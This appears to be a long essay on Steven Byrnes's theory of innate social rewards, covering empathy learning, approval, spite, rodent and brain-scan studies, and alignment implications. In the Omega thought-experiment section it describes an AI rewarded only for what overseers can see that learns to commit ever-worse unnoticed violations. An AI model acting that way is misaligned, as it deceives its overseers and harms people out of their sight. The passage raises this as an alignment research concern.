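Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that such mistakes don't last. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking one doesn't make someone who has tasted both like the other. Eating tofu yourself and watching a friend eat it are at least as different, because only the first fills your stomach.

You can check the argument with the temporal-difference update. Suppose eating tofu gives you a reward of 1, and your own meals have given the concept "tofu being eaten" a weight of 1. The first time you watch Ahmed eat some, your value estimate is also 1, but your reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of "tofu being eaten" falls to 0.9 and the weight of "it's Ahmed" falls from 0 to −0.1. The next time, the estimate is 0.8, and after ten such meals it is about 0.11. Meanwhile, your own meals keep pushing the weight of "tofu being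 eaten" back towards 1. In the end, its weight is 1 and the weight of "it's Ahmed" is −1, so your value estimate is 1 when you eat tofu and 0 when Ahmed does.

Byrnes accepts that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, and that some physical reactions could persist, such as tensing your stomach when you see another person punched. Tensing takes almost no effort, so it would be worth doing even if a real blow followed only 2% of the time, and the brain gains little by correcting it.

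One of the replies pointed out that the easiest way to predict people is to simulate them with your own brain, which would activate some of the same machinery as having their feelings yourself. Byrnes added a footnote accepting this, and only denies that the simulation comes with any wish for the other person to be well.

Another reader argued that the right surroundings might be enough to make children value other people's happiness. Small children depend on others and are more likely to be fed when the people around them are content, so they learn to care whether others are happy. Being nice then continues to benefit them in almost every later setting. The reader cited psychopaths who had grown up with abuse, where kindness brought no benefit. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits as soon as circumstances change. He had been forbidden to drive throughout his childhood, yet started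 without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that teenagers often care little about their parents' feelings even while they still depend on their parents.

Byrnes's argument about motives is stronger than the reader's. Learned self-interest explains why people are nice to those who can return the favour, but it doesn't so easily explain why anyone would mind the suffering of a stranger who can't. The reader's account may still explain a good deal of ordinary politeness.

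Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than it first appears. The same reader also pointed out that small additions to the brain's circuitry could preserve the accidental empathy, and Millidge had said something similar when Byrnes first challenged him. Byrnes did not object in principle, but wanted to know what the additions were. One answer is his own circuit, which starts from the same overlap and switches off the learning that would otherwise remove it.

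### Cells that respond to another's pain

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the brain represents a person's own pain and other people's pain in overlapping ways. The best evidence at the level of single cells comes from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) implanted probes in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats. This region is also active in people who feel pain or see others in pain. Each rat watched another receive electric shocks to its feet. In control trials, the shock went to a grid beside the other rat and hurt neither rat. In separate sessions, the watching rat felt a painful laser on its own paws or tail, or heard a tone that it had learned to fear.

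Of the 84 cells the researchers isolated, 59 responded more when the other rat was hurt than in the control trials. Of these 59, 28 also responded to the rat's own laser pain and 14 to the tone, including 3 that responded to both. At the threshold the researchers used, about 3 of the 59 would have appeared to respond to the laser by chance alone. A program trained to estimate the intensity of the other rat's shocks from the cells' activity could also estimate the intensity of the rat's own pain. When the researchers temporarily shut down the region in other rats, those rats froze less while watching shocks but just as much at the tone.

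This is strong evidence that the overlap exists and that the region contributes to behaviour, but much weaker evidence for Byrnes's gate. By subtraction, 20 of the 59 cells responded to the other rat's shocks but to neither the laser nor the tone. A brain could use cells like these to tell another's pain from its own, without a person flag. Carrillo and colleagues also caution that differences in arousal may explain some of the cells' preferences.

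A rat that freezes may also be afraid for itself. The researchers had shocked the watching rats two or three weeks earlier, because rats need that experience to react strongly to another's distress. Byrnes's theory predicts this need, since the predictor can learn to recognise pain only from the animal's own pain. But a simpler explanation also predicts it: a rat hears its own squeaks during the shocks and learns that squeaks mean danger.

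Activity across the recording sites was weaker in the last five trials than in the first five when the rats watched shocks or heard the tone, but not when they felt the laser. Byrnes argued against Millidge that a learned association would fade like this if no pain followed. Byrnes's own proposed circuit is supposed to prevent such fading, at least in one predictor. But the decline may only be short-term adaptation, and nobody knows whether these cells are related to that predictor.

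The human evidence is less precise. Carrillo and colleagues cite findings that the region responds more strongly to others' pain in more empathic people and less strongly in people with psychopathy. But brain scans combine the activity of millions of neurons, and a program trained on scans to distinguish levels of another person's pain failed to distinguish levels of the observer's own pain. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, write that rodents share others' distress through the cingulate cortex, amygdala and insula, which are also central to human empathy. They add that nobody can know directly what this feels like to a rat.

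### Friends, strangers and the need for company

Some experiments suggest that rodents respond differently to familiar animals than to strangers. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes one in which researchers injected pairs of mice with acetic acid, which is painful and makes them writhe. Mice writhed more alongside a cagemate that was also in pain, but not alongside a mouse from another cage. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats released other rats from a restraint only if they felt friendly towards them.

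These results fit a friend-or-enemy setting, but they show only that the response weakens. Under the theory, it also reverses for enemies, and Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether a rat will make an effort to make a rat it hates suffer. He also notes that rats might help each other without any simulation, if they find happy squeaks rewarding.

There is better evidence that the hypothalamus contains innate circuits that regulate social contact. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied why mice seek more contact than usual after isolation. They found two connected groups of cells in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus. One group is active during isolation and makes the mouse seek company, while the other is active at reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough company. In The Transmitter's *Soft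 touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the work, compares the pair to the "counter" that tracks how much an animal needs to eat. The 2023 preprint of the study reports that mice need touch to register the presence of others and satisfy their desire for company.

Other researchers have had mixed results with cells in the same area. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025) describes preoptic cells that became active when female mice met another female after three days alone. Temporarily silencing these cells reduced sniffing, calling and mounting. Killing them reduced only the mounting, perhaps because other cells took over the sniffing and calling. Activating them in mice that had not been alone increased sniffing and calling but not mounting.

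Byrnes guesses that the person flag is in this part of the hypothalamus, and the finding that a simple sense such as touch strongly affects social circuits there gives his guess some support. But the cells that Liu and colleagues describe track how much company a mouse has had, as a hunger circuit tracks food. The person flag would have to switch on and off within a fraction of a second and alter attention each time, so a mouse could have these cells without having a person flag.

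### What would test the circuit

Several steps have no direct evidence at all. The measurements in this table are possible tests, of which only the one for the shared person flag comes from Byrnes:

| Proposed step | Evidence so far | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Different detectors trigger one person flag | Evidence for detectors, none for a shared flag | Trace where a face detector sends its signals and study each target |
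| Thoughts of absent people trigger the flag | None | Record from the flag's cells while an animal expects a companion it can't yet sense |
| The predictor learns only during attention to the body | None | Check whether its response to pain changes after the animal has watched others in pain |
| The flag withdraws attention from the body | None | Measure the cortex's response to heartbeats just after a face appears |
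| A gate marks the feeling as someone else's | None | Silence the flag and see whether innate circuits still respond to another's pain |
| The reaction reverses for enemies | None in rodents, on Byrnes's reading | See whether an animal will work to hurt a rival it could ignore |

Brain scans are probably too slow for most of this, since they measure changes in blood flow that take seconds. Pupil size is a little better because it can follow changes in arousal over about a second.

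Byrnes hopes for a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons in a brain. He thinks a mouse connectome is possible within years and that, with enough funding, even a human one could come before AGI. A connectome could show whether the detectors converge on one small group of cells, and whether that group connects to the systems that control attention. If the detectors didn't converge anywhere, that would be strong evidence against the person flag. But a wiring diagram doesn't show when a predictor learns or when a gate opens, so researchers would still have to record from the cells in a living animal. And if mice lacked the circuit, humans might still have it.

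## Sympathy, approval, pride and spite as rewards

In Steven Byrnes's theory, just thinking about what another person feels can be pleasant or unpleasant. *Social drives 1* sorts these rewards by whether you regard that person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether their feelings are about you.

| | Their feeling isn't about you | Their feeling is about you |
|---|---|---|
| You regard them as a friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
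| You regard them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. A "friend" here is anyone you like or admire, including celebrities you have never met. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend likes you or what you are doing, and unpleasant to think that she is annoyed with you. The signs are reversed for enemies, which produces two forms of spite. Schadenfreude Reward makes it pleasant to think that an enemy is miserable, and Provocation Reward gives you a reason to pick a fight with him.

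Sympathy, approval, pride and spite are names for groups of situations, not for four parts of the brain. Byrnes imagines listing every thought that triggers the social circuit over one person's life, and he expects the list to fall into loose clusters. He thinks the same cells produce sympathy and approval, because a friend's smile has much the same effect on the circuit whether she is smiling at her dinner or at you. Different cells probably deal with friends and enemies, but nobody has identified either group. He attributes love, lust, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared to other circuits.

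Some social feelings don't fit the table well. A reader of *Social drives 1* asked about envy of a friend's award, admiration for a rival and compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. The reader quoted Tesser and colleagues, who wrote in 1988 that the closer you are to someone, the more threatening it is when they outperform you at something you care about.

Byrnes replied that he no longer considers envy a social instinct. In his view, if Sally is drinking juice and you can't have any, you feel the same frustrated craving as when you find no juice in your lunch bag during a shortage. You may then start to see Sally as an enemy because she reminds you of that craving. As for the rival and the soldier, he thinks the friend-or-enemy setting can change within a second or two as your attention moves. Someone can deplore Genghis Khan's massacres and admire his leadership in the same sentence. This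 is plausible, but a setting that changes so fast can explain almost any mixture of feelings after the fact.

### Rewards from a thought alone

Approval Reward depends on your belief about what someone thinks of you, as with the compliment that you understood only an hour later. Sympathy Reward also depends on belief. If a friend abroad breaks her leg on Monday and you hear about it on Thursday, you feel nothing on Tuesday, when she is in the most pain, and awful on Thursday, when she may be comfortable. You would be just as upset if the news were wrong, until somebody corrected it. If two brothers read the same ambiguous message from her, only the one who takes it as bad news would be distressed. Spite also works at a distance, as when someone enjoys picturing a rival's reaction to a rejection letter.

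Because these rewards depend on what you think someone feels, they can be wrong about it. *Social drives 2*, which Byrnes also published in November 2025, gives the example of an eight-year-old who begs Byrnes to watch the end of a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care whether the boy wins. He watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks off. The boy beams and thanks him. According to Byrnes, winning makes the boy happy, so the boy's thought of someone watching him win includes happiness, and he gets the reward for pleasing that person.

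He first put this down to the "typical mind fallacy", the assumption that other people share your tastes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he leans instead towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, though he is still unsure of the details. Cross-talk wouldn't require the boy to believe anything false. This matters because people tend to lose false beliefs as they learn more, whereas cross-talk might last.

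### Pride and the imagined audience

If the thought of being admired is rewarding, you can get some of that reward by imagining how a friend would react if she saw you now. Byrnes thinks this produces only a faint version of the reward you would get from impressing her in person, but it is immediate and takes no effort. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing, and suspects that it is a large part of what we call pride.

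His evidence is mostly introspection. When someone he respects praises one of his posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, even though rereading it is a waste of time. He eventually decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he reread it.

The audience can be imaginary in a stronger sense. People try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although they can't expect praise from the cartoon character. This is easier to explain if the reward comes from the thought of approval than if people only want approval itself.

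In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes uses a man called Alex to show why pride can attach to an act and not only to its results. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex has made a mistake at work and could hide it so well that Hugh would go on thinking him honest. That plan would please the real Hugh later. But Alex is considering the plan now, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

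| Plan | Approval expected from Hugh later | Imagined Hugh's reaction to the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hide it and pass for honest | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Alex admits the mistake, whereas a man who cared only about Hugh's later approval would hide it. Alex would still admit it if the deception were safer, because his discomfort, like the penalty h for the thought of harm, doesn't depend on the chance of being caught. But he would hide the mistake if doing so also saved his job and that was worth another 1.0.

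Byrnes calls pride a non-consequentialist desire, meaning that it isn't only about how the world ends up. *Reward Function Design* has a simpler example, a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. He is wasting his money if he only cares which pizza he eats, but if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting cheap entertainment. In that case he wants something to happen along the way, as Alex wants to be honest while he deals with his mistake.

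A desire for future status is different because any way of gaining status would satisfy it. Someone who wanted only to be admired would not object to drugging people into admiring him, if that worked. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward produces both kinds of desire, and that most people want real praise as well as a good opinion of themselves.

What people take pride in depends partly on whom they admire. A 13-year-old may copy the 17-year-olds at school and deliberately ignore the customs of 40-year-olds. Bob may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends look up to connoisseurs. But pride can also start from a person's own tastes. Bob may instead love wine first, come to admire others who talk about it enthusiastically, and then enjoy the thought of being someone they would admire. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty in this second way. He hates being confused, so he admires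 clear and truthful people and wants to be one.

Byrnes also thinks approval affects which wishes people regard as their own. Suppose you like both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire walkers, you will probably say that you didn't go for a walk because you're addicted to a silly book. If they admire readers, you will probably say that restlessness kept you from reading. You tend to picture yourself from outside, so it feels good to picture yourself with a wish that others would admire, and that wish seems to be your own. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this tendency to an instinct for self-deception. He used to attribute it to wishful thinking, but now thinks the association between one's self-image and other people's opinions is enough to explain it.

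### Why people look away

If the thought of a friend's pain is unpleasant, you can get rid of the unpleasantness by helping her or by changing what you think. The invented numbers for Anna's stubbed toe gave a reward of −0.32, the product of the person flag (1), the friend-or-enemy setting (0.8), your arousal (1) and her apparent feeling (−0.4). Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail, and each of them would improve that number:

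| What changes in your mind | New reward |
|---|---|
| You think about something else | 0 |
| You stop seeing her as a person (flag = 0) | 0 |
| You come to see her as an enemy (setting = −0.5) | +0.20 |
| You decide she is unimportant (arousal = 0.5) | −0.16 |
| You persuade yourself it hardly hurt (feeling = −0.1) | −0.08 |

Fetching ice might also reduce her pain to −0.1. Your reward would then be −0.08, the same as if you had persuaded yourself that she was hardly hurt. A reward that depends on thoughts can be the same for real help and for a comforting mistake. People can't believe whatever they like, but they can choose what to pay attention to, and they are good at finding excuses.

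Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, since people admire compassion and enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. This would also explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they knew about the problem, since sympathy alone would only return them to how they felt before. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on something unpleasant, and love or a general interest in other people may stop them from turning away.

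Stronger sympathy doesn't necessarily lead to more help, because people may avoid distress that overwhelms them. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. You might pick up one piece that spoils the view, but if someone had emptied a dumpster on the grass, you would sit somewhere else. One reader told him that she found other people's distress exhausting as a child and feels very little of it as an adult. This fits his explanation, though people's memories of how their feelings developed are weak evidence.

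Experiments confirm that people avoid empathy, but it isn't clear that pain is the reason. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between sharing the feelings of a person in a photograph and merely describing the person. In 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose to empathise about 35% of the time. They avoided empathy even when the faces were happy, although Sympathy Reward should have made sharing those feelings attractive. They described empathy as hard work, and stopped avoiding it when the researchers led them to think they were good at it.

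In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman put Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket's entrances. When the ringers asked for money aloud instead of just ringing, donations rose by more than half, but roughly a third of shoppers used another door to avoid them. Those shoppers may have wanted to avoid thinking about poverty, or just to avoid the embarrassment of saying no. In Byrnes's terms, the embarrassment would be Approval Reward.

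The risk of blame is another reason to keep away. A blogger called Jai coined the phrase "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics" for the habit of blaming people who get involved with a problem and don't solve it, even if they have made it better, while ignoring people who did nothing. Byrnes thinks this comes from how people judge their friends. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, others learn nothing about her from her failure to help. If she deals with him calmly and leaves him still suffering, she seems not to care. Onlookers learn to watch for an overwhelming wish to help, so someone who does a little good in a businesslike way looks worse to them than someone who was never there.

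Ceasing to see people as people is the most serious of the five failures. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla and his co-authors review the research and conclude that hostile emotions can promote dehumanization. This suggests that two of the five failures often occur together, with hatred first and dehumanization following. But they should have different effects. Someone who no longer sees a victim as a person gets a reward of 0 and becomes indifferent. To enjoy the victim's suffering, he must still see a person who can suffer. Dehumanization in Byrnes's sense can therefore explain neglect better than deliberate cruelty.

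Sympathy can also go to the wrong things, or go too far. Byrnes's examples of misplaced sympathy are Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, and people who worry about teddy bears. Too much concern for the person in front of you can harm someone else, or harm that person later. Sympathy alone would even make you want to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is why people mostly don't want to do this, since the friend would be furious.

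### Brain scans of social reward

Several teams have scanned people's brains to see whether areas that respond to rewards such as money also respond to other people's fortunes and opinions. Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while some of the money went to a food bank. Reward areas became more active even when the transfer was compulsory, like a tax, and more active still when the women chose to give. Women whose reward areas responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also gave more.

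The compulsory transfers are good evidence for something like Sympathy Reward, because nobody earns credit for paying a tax. The extra response to voluntary giving could be pride, although people may simply enjoy making a choice.

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, told 19 people what strangers supposedly thought of them, and in another session let them win money. Favorable opinions activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those that responded to money.

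*Empathic Neural Responses Are Modulated by the Perceived Fairness of Others* (Singer, Seymour and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people's response to someone's pain depends on how fairly that person has behaved. Sixteen men and 16 women played a money game with two actors, one of whom played fairly and one unfairly. The researchers then scanned the volunteers while the actors received painful shocks. Both sexes showed activity in pain-related brain areas when the fair player was hurt. When the unfair player was hurt, the men showed significantly less of this activity and more activity in reward areas. The men who most wanted revenge had the strongest reward response. The women showed neither effect clearly. The researchers warned that the use of physical punishment may have affected the difference between the sexes.

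Sports fans show a similar pattern. Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske (2011), in *Us Versus Them*, scanned 18 devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees, two rival baseball teams. A reward area of the brain responded when the rival team failed, even when it was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response said they were more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a supporter of the rival team.

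Together these studies support the idea that friendship and enmity change the value of another person's pleasure or pain, though all the samples are small. None of them tests Provocation Reward, because the unfair player and the rival team weren't upset with the people in the scanner.

The scans also can't show that any of these rewards is innate. The areas that responded include the striatum, where Byrnes locates the learned value function. The striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value. Praise might activate it because people have learned that those who are well liked get more help. To find an innate social reward, researchers would have to look at small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which ordinary scans can't separate.

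### Whether people mainly want a good reputation

A popular rival theory holds that people mainly want prestige, and that they help, tell the truth and follow norms so that others will think more of them later. According to the theory, people may not feel this motive because they are better at winning prestige when they deceive themselves about it. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson defend a version of this in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018).

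Byrnes thinks the prestige theory is slightly wrong about motives. Suppose you are about to give Zoe good news. According to the theory, you look forward to her thinking better of you afterwards. Byrnes thinks you look forward to her being pleased when you tell her, and that a better reputation is a side effect. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict much the same behaviour.

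He argues for an immediate reward from the premise that a person wants something either because it has regularly come just before an innate reward, or because the person is consciously using it to get something else. People enjoy being liked without thinking about what it will bring them, so he concludes that being liked must be rewarding in itself. This argument is incomplete, because being liked could also gain its value the way the right corridor did for the charging robot, by regularly leading to food, help and company.

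Sociopaths are a better argument for an innate difference. They can fully understand the value of a good reputation, and some are skilled at getting one. Yet the psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals for pity as one of the best signs of a sociopath. Most people dislike being pitied, even when it is useful. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward, so they have no reason to avoid seeking pity. He guesses that they have unusually low arousal, which would weaken all the social rewards but leave hunger at normal strength. A theory based only on learned advantage explains less well why someone who is good at managing other people's opinions feels no pride or shame about them.

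The theories should differ most when nobody will ever find out that someone broke a norm. Byrnes thinks people still feel some reluctance then, because the situation resembles others in which someone caught them. Similarly, you can be nervous sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if you know it can't get out. But he expects this reluctance to be weak in some cases, and gives reasons why people would break norms if they were sure they could get away with it.

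*Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1994) describes an experiment in which students were given $10 to divide with a stranger, and not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. About two thirds gave nothing, far more than when the experimenters could see. This supports the reputation theory. The remaining third may have acted from sympathy or pride, or may not have trusted that their choices were anonymous.

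A reader pointed out that people feel guilty about things that nobody will discover, and sometimes punish themselves. Byrnes suggested that someone who has been wronged usually stops being angry once the culprit has suffered enough. A culprit who wants to be forgiven therefore learns that suffering helps, and may make himself suffer even when nobody is there to see it. Byrnes described much of this reply as low-confidence brainstorming.

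Byrnes also examined his own honesty and concluded that he is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct. When he is tempted to say something false, he imagines being caught, which seems to support the reputation theory, but he has the same worry when the other person wouldn't mind the lie. He is also hardly bothered by annoying people in public if he is sure he is right.

A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* doubted that this kind of motive matters much. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of a historical or fictional figure. People in those fields seemed to want approval from living colleagues. Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they expect those they love most to despise them for it, then brains are capable of it. He wants to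 ask how they do it, not what people mainly do. This is a fair defence of his narrower claim, but it doesn't refute the commenter's observation about most people.

The imagined audience also makes the theory difficult to refute, because if an act pleased no real person, one can always say that it pleased an imagined one. A reader proposed several experiments, including one that would record activity in people's cheek and brow muscles while they switched between thinking about a rival's good and bad qualities. If admiration and enmity can't occur together, the two sets of muscles should tense alternately. Byrnes was sceptical of nearly all such experiments. He said that he could easily explain either result, since nobody knows what a participant is thinking or how faces reflect the settings in his theory. He is therefore relying mainly on how well his account fits everyday life.

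### Whether morality comes from culture

For thousands of years, people who loved their families and wanted their neighbours' respect also bought and sold human beings. Someone who thinks morality is mostly learned can reasonably ask why innate sympathy didn't prevent this.

Byrnes counts indifference to slaves as a failure of sympathy, and slave owners could use all the ways of avoiding sympathy that he describes. They could avoid looking, regard slaves as unimportant or less than human, or tell themselves that slaves were content, and they had a great deal to gain by doing so. Approval Reward would have made matters worse, because the people an owner admired usually owned slaves too, and a man could be proud of owning slaves in a society that admired slave owners.

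This is a good explanation of how slavery could coexist with innate sympathy. But the people who abolished slavery must have had the same drives, since human genes can't have changed much in the few generations it took a society to go from generally accepting slavery to generally condemning it. Something else must account for the change. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because Approval Reward doesn't determine which conduct people admire. He writes that a group can come to care deeply about almost anything, from honesty to baggy jeans, because its members care about one another's opinions. On this view, innate drives motivate people to follow norms, but much of what those norms require comes from culture.

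In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that humans inherit general learning processes found in many species, not mechanisms specialised for norms, and that children build the rest of their norm psychology through contact with other people. Byrnes doesn't propose an innate module for rules either, so the two partly agree. Heyes's earlier book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) also allows that genetic evolution made humans unusually tolerant of one another and motivated by company. The remaining dispute is whether evolution added a reward for other people's good opinion, or whether children learn to value it because it brings them other things.

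Approval may also be a way of passing on culture. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, social approval and disapproval spread norms from person to person by acting as reward and punishment. This can happen only if people find approval rewarding, so a theory of cultural learning may need something like Approval Reward, though this reward doesn't have to be innate.

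It is less obvious how people come to enforce norms. A reader of *Social drives 2* observed that you can impress an honest friend by condemning a liar only if she already takes condemnation as a sign that you value honesty. She couldn't have learned this if nobody had ever punished anyone. Byrnes proposed that people first learn what anger means from quarrels that have nothing to do with norms. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading makes Alice less likely to get pizza, so Alice gets angry with her. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry about things they care about. Anger at a liar can then show an honest friend that you value honesty.

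Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how a conflict over dinner moves a sister from friend towards enemy. The story also doesn't show that approval is an innate reward, since the reader would have the same problem if people had only learned to want approval.

Byrnes often cites twin studies, which suggest that genes account for a good deal of the difference in personality between adults of the same culture. This is part of why he prefers to explain such differences by the strength of innate drives. Twin studies can help explain why one person is more eager to please than another, but not why people today reject slavery when their ancestors accepted it, because twins who grow up in the same society learn broadly the same norms.

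## Rewards that update only in particular situations

People sometimes care about the suffering of others they will never meet. This is odd if the brain learns compassion with the help of innate detectors, because those detectors respond only to people who are present. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes proposed that part of the brain's motivation system learns only while other people are present. In 2026 he corrected the conclusion he had drawn from this.

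### Omega and the aliens

In Byrnes's thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers you a button. If you press it, a humanlike alien gets an annoying speck of dust in its eye, and Omega permanently prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. The alien lives so far away that nothing it does can ever affect you, and nobody will ever know what you did. Byrnes would press the button. Omega then comes back every day with a worse offer. Byrnes would refuse the day 10 offer, in which pressing the button destroys a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens and gets your spouse a small bubble tea.

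He compares this with an AI whose reward depends only on what its overseers can see. If his argument about concealment is right, small unnoticed violations eventually lead the AI to accept much worse offers. The person and the AI both face increasingly harmful options with no risk of punishment, but only the AI learns to take them.

Byrnes's first explanation is that the thought of the dying aliens is immediately unpleasant for the person, like a stubbed toe, whereas the AI loses nothing unless somebody catches it.

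But it isn't obvious why the thought stays unpleasant. These aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, and they are too far away for any innate detector to respond to them anyway. You could think about them every day for a year without any detector registering a person. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn not to classify the aliens as people.

### A switch for learning

Byrnes's 2025 answer is that the brain doesn't learn from the detectors' silence. He puts this in words, but one extra factor in the simple predictor's learning rule expresses it:

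Δw = η·g·(y − wx)·x

Here x is the activity of the concept "someone" in your thoughts, and w is the weight that connects this concept to the person flag, the innate signal that you are perceiving or thinking of another person. The label y comes from the innate detectors, Δw is the change in the weight, and η is the learning rate, which earlier formulas called α. The switch g is 1 when the detectors confirm that a person is present, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the g in the formula for compassion, this g affects only learning. When it is 0, the predictor still outputs wx and can still set off the person flag.

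Suppose x = 1, η = 0.1 and w starts at 1. If every thought of an absent person counted as a label of 0, each would reduce the weight by 10%. It would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, reaching 0.48 after 7 thoughts and 0.12 after 20. With g = 0, the weight stays at 1 however often you think about people who aren't there.

This could determine whether you press the button. Suppose the bubble tea is worth 0.3 to you, and the thought of the destroyed planet is worth −w × 1, where w is the weight. With w = 1, pressing the button is worth −0.7, so you refuse. If w fell by a tenth each time you thought of absent people, it would be about 0.28 after 12 such thoughts. Pressing would then be worth about +0.02, so you would do it.

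Meeting real people would raise the weight again, but the predictor wouldn't keep responding to the aliens for long. The agent that closed its eyes to avoid a spider eventually learned that only visible spiders matter. Similarly, the predictor would learn to rely on signs that a person is in the room.

Defer-to-predictor mode gives the same result. In this mode, the predictor's own output becomes the label when the innate circuit has no evidence. The label y then equals wx, so the error is wx − wx = 0, and w stays at 1 even if g = 1. The brain may therefore need only an innate circuit that treats an empty room as no evidence either way, without a separate switch.

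If the real switch between modes is more like a weighted average, as Byrnes suspects, the protection would be only partial. Suppose the label is 90% the predictor's output and 10% the zero from the detectors. Each thought of an absent person would then reduce the weight by 1%, so it would fall to 0.93 after 7 thoughts, 0.82 after 20, and half its starting value after 69. People think about absent friends far more often than that, so they would need regular contact with real people to keep their compassion at full strength.

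Byrnes considers a similar possibility in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so kindness may need occasional encounters with people who could catch them misbehaving. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee met other people every day, so he is poor evidence about isolation. The optimist also hopes that if humans do need such encounters, an AI's designers could find the parameter responsible and change it.

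### How far the thought experiment goes

One commenter doubted that most people are as scrupulous as Byrnes, and thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. The commenter also thought that the police and our dependence on one another restrain people more than compassion does. Byrnes agreed. He cites human kindness as proof that a brain can produce it, and doesn't claim that it is common.

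Another commenter pointed out that most people eat meat although they know that animals suffer for it, so there are examples of indifference closer to home than distant aliens. Byrnes replied that indifference is the default and needs no explanation. People are indifferent to countless things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. He finds it puzzling that a learning algorithm ever produces anything other than indifference.

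Byrnes also thinks that most learned likes and dislikes fade once the rewards stop, as a robot's liking for a broken charger does. He regards predictors that stop learning as exceptions, so he needs a specific reason to think compassion is one of them.

### Phobias and trapped priors

A predictor that doesn't learn from the absence of people might not learn from the absence of danger either. Suppose just thinking of a spider causes strong arousal. According to Byrnes, the brain has no innate signal that garden spiders are harmless, so the arousal can keep confirming the prediction that caused it, even after thousands of harmless encounters. He connects this with what the writer Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors", expectations so strong that contrary experience fails to correct them.

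Phobias tend to last. *Childhood generalized specific phobia as an early marker of internalizing psychopathology* reports on surveys of 123,628 people with a mean age of 42. Of these people, 7.6% had had a specific phobia at some time, usually starting before age 13, and about three quarters of those with a phobia had still had it in the past year. Only 22% had been treated for it. But people with phobias avoid what they fear, so many of them may have had few harmless experiences with it to learn from.

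Exposure therapy is a better test, because a therapist makes sure that the patient has those experiences. *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety, posttraumatic stress* (2014) recommends it as the treatment of choice for specific phobias. The therapy would be useless if the fear predictor learned only when an innate detector confirmed danger.

It can also work quickly. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* reviews six studies in adults that compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions, and patients improved with both. Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) found much the same in children in *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*. *The Effect of Personality Traits on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Outcomes* reports a trial with 40 pharmacy students who were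 afraid of rats. Average fear scores fell from 72 to 19 after one session and from 87 to 18 after several, and all the students could handle rats afterwards.

The brain can evidently treat the absence of harm as a label of 0, at least for ordinary phobias. This fits Byrnes's framework if an innate circuit ends the fear reaction after a person has spent long enough near a harmless spider, just as a circuit ends salivation when no food comes. Such a circuit would also fit the guidelines' finding that prolonged exposure works better.

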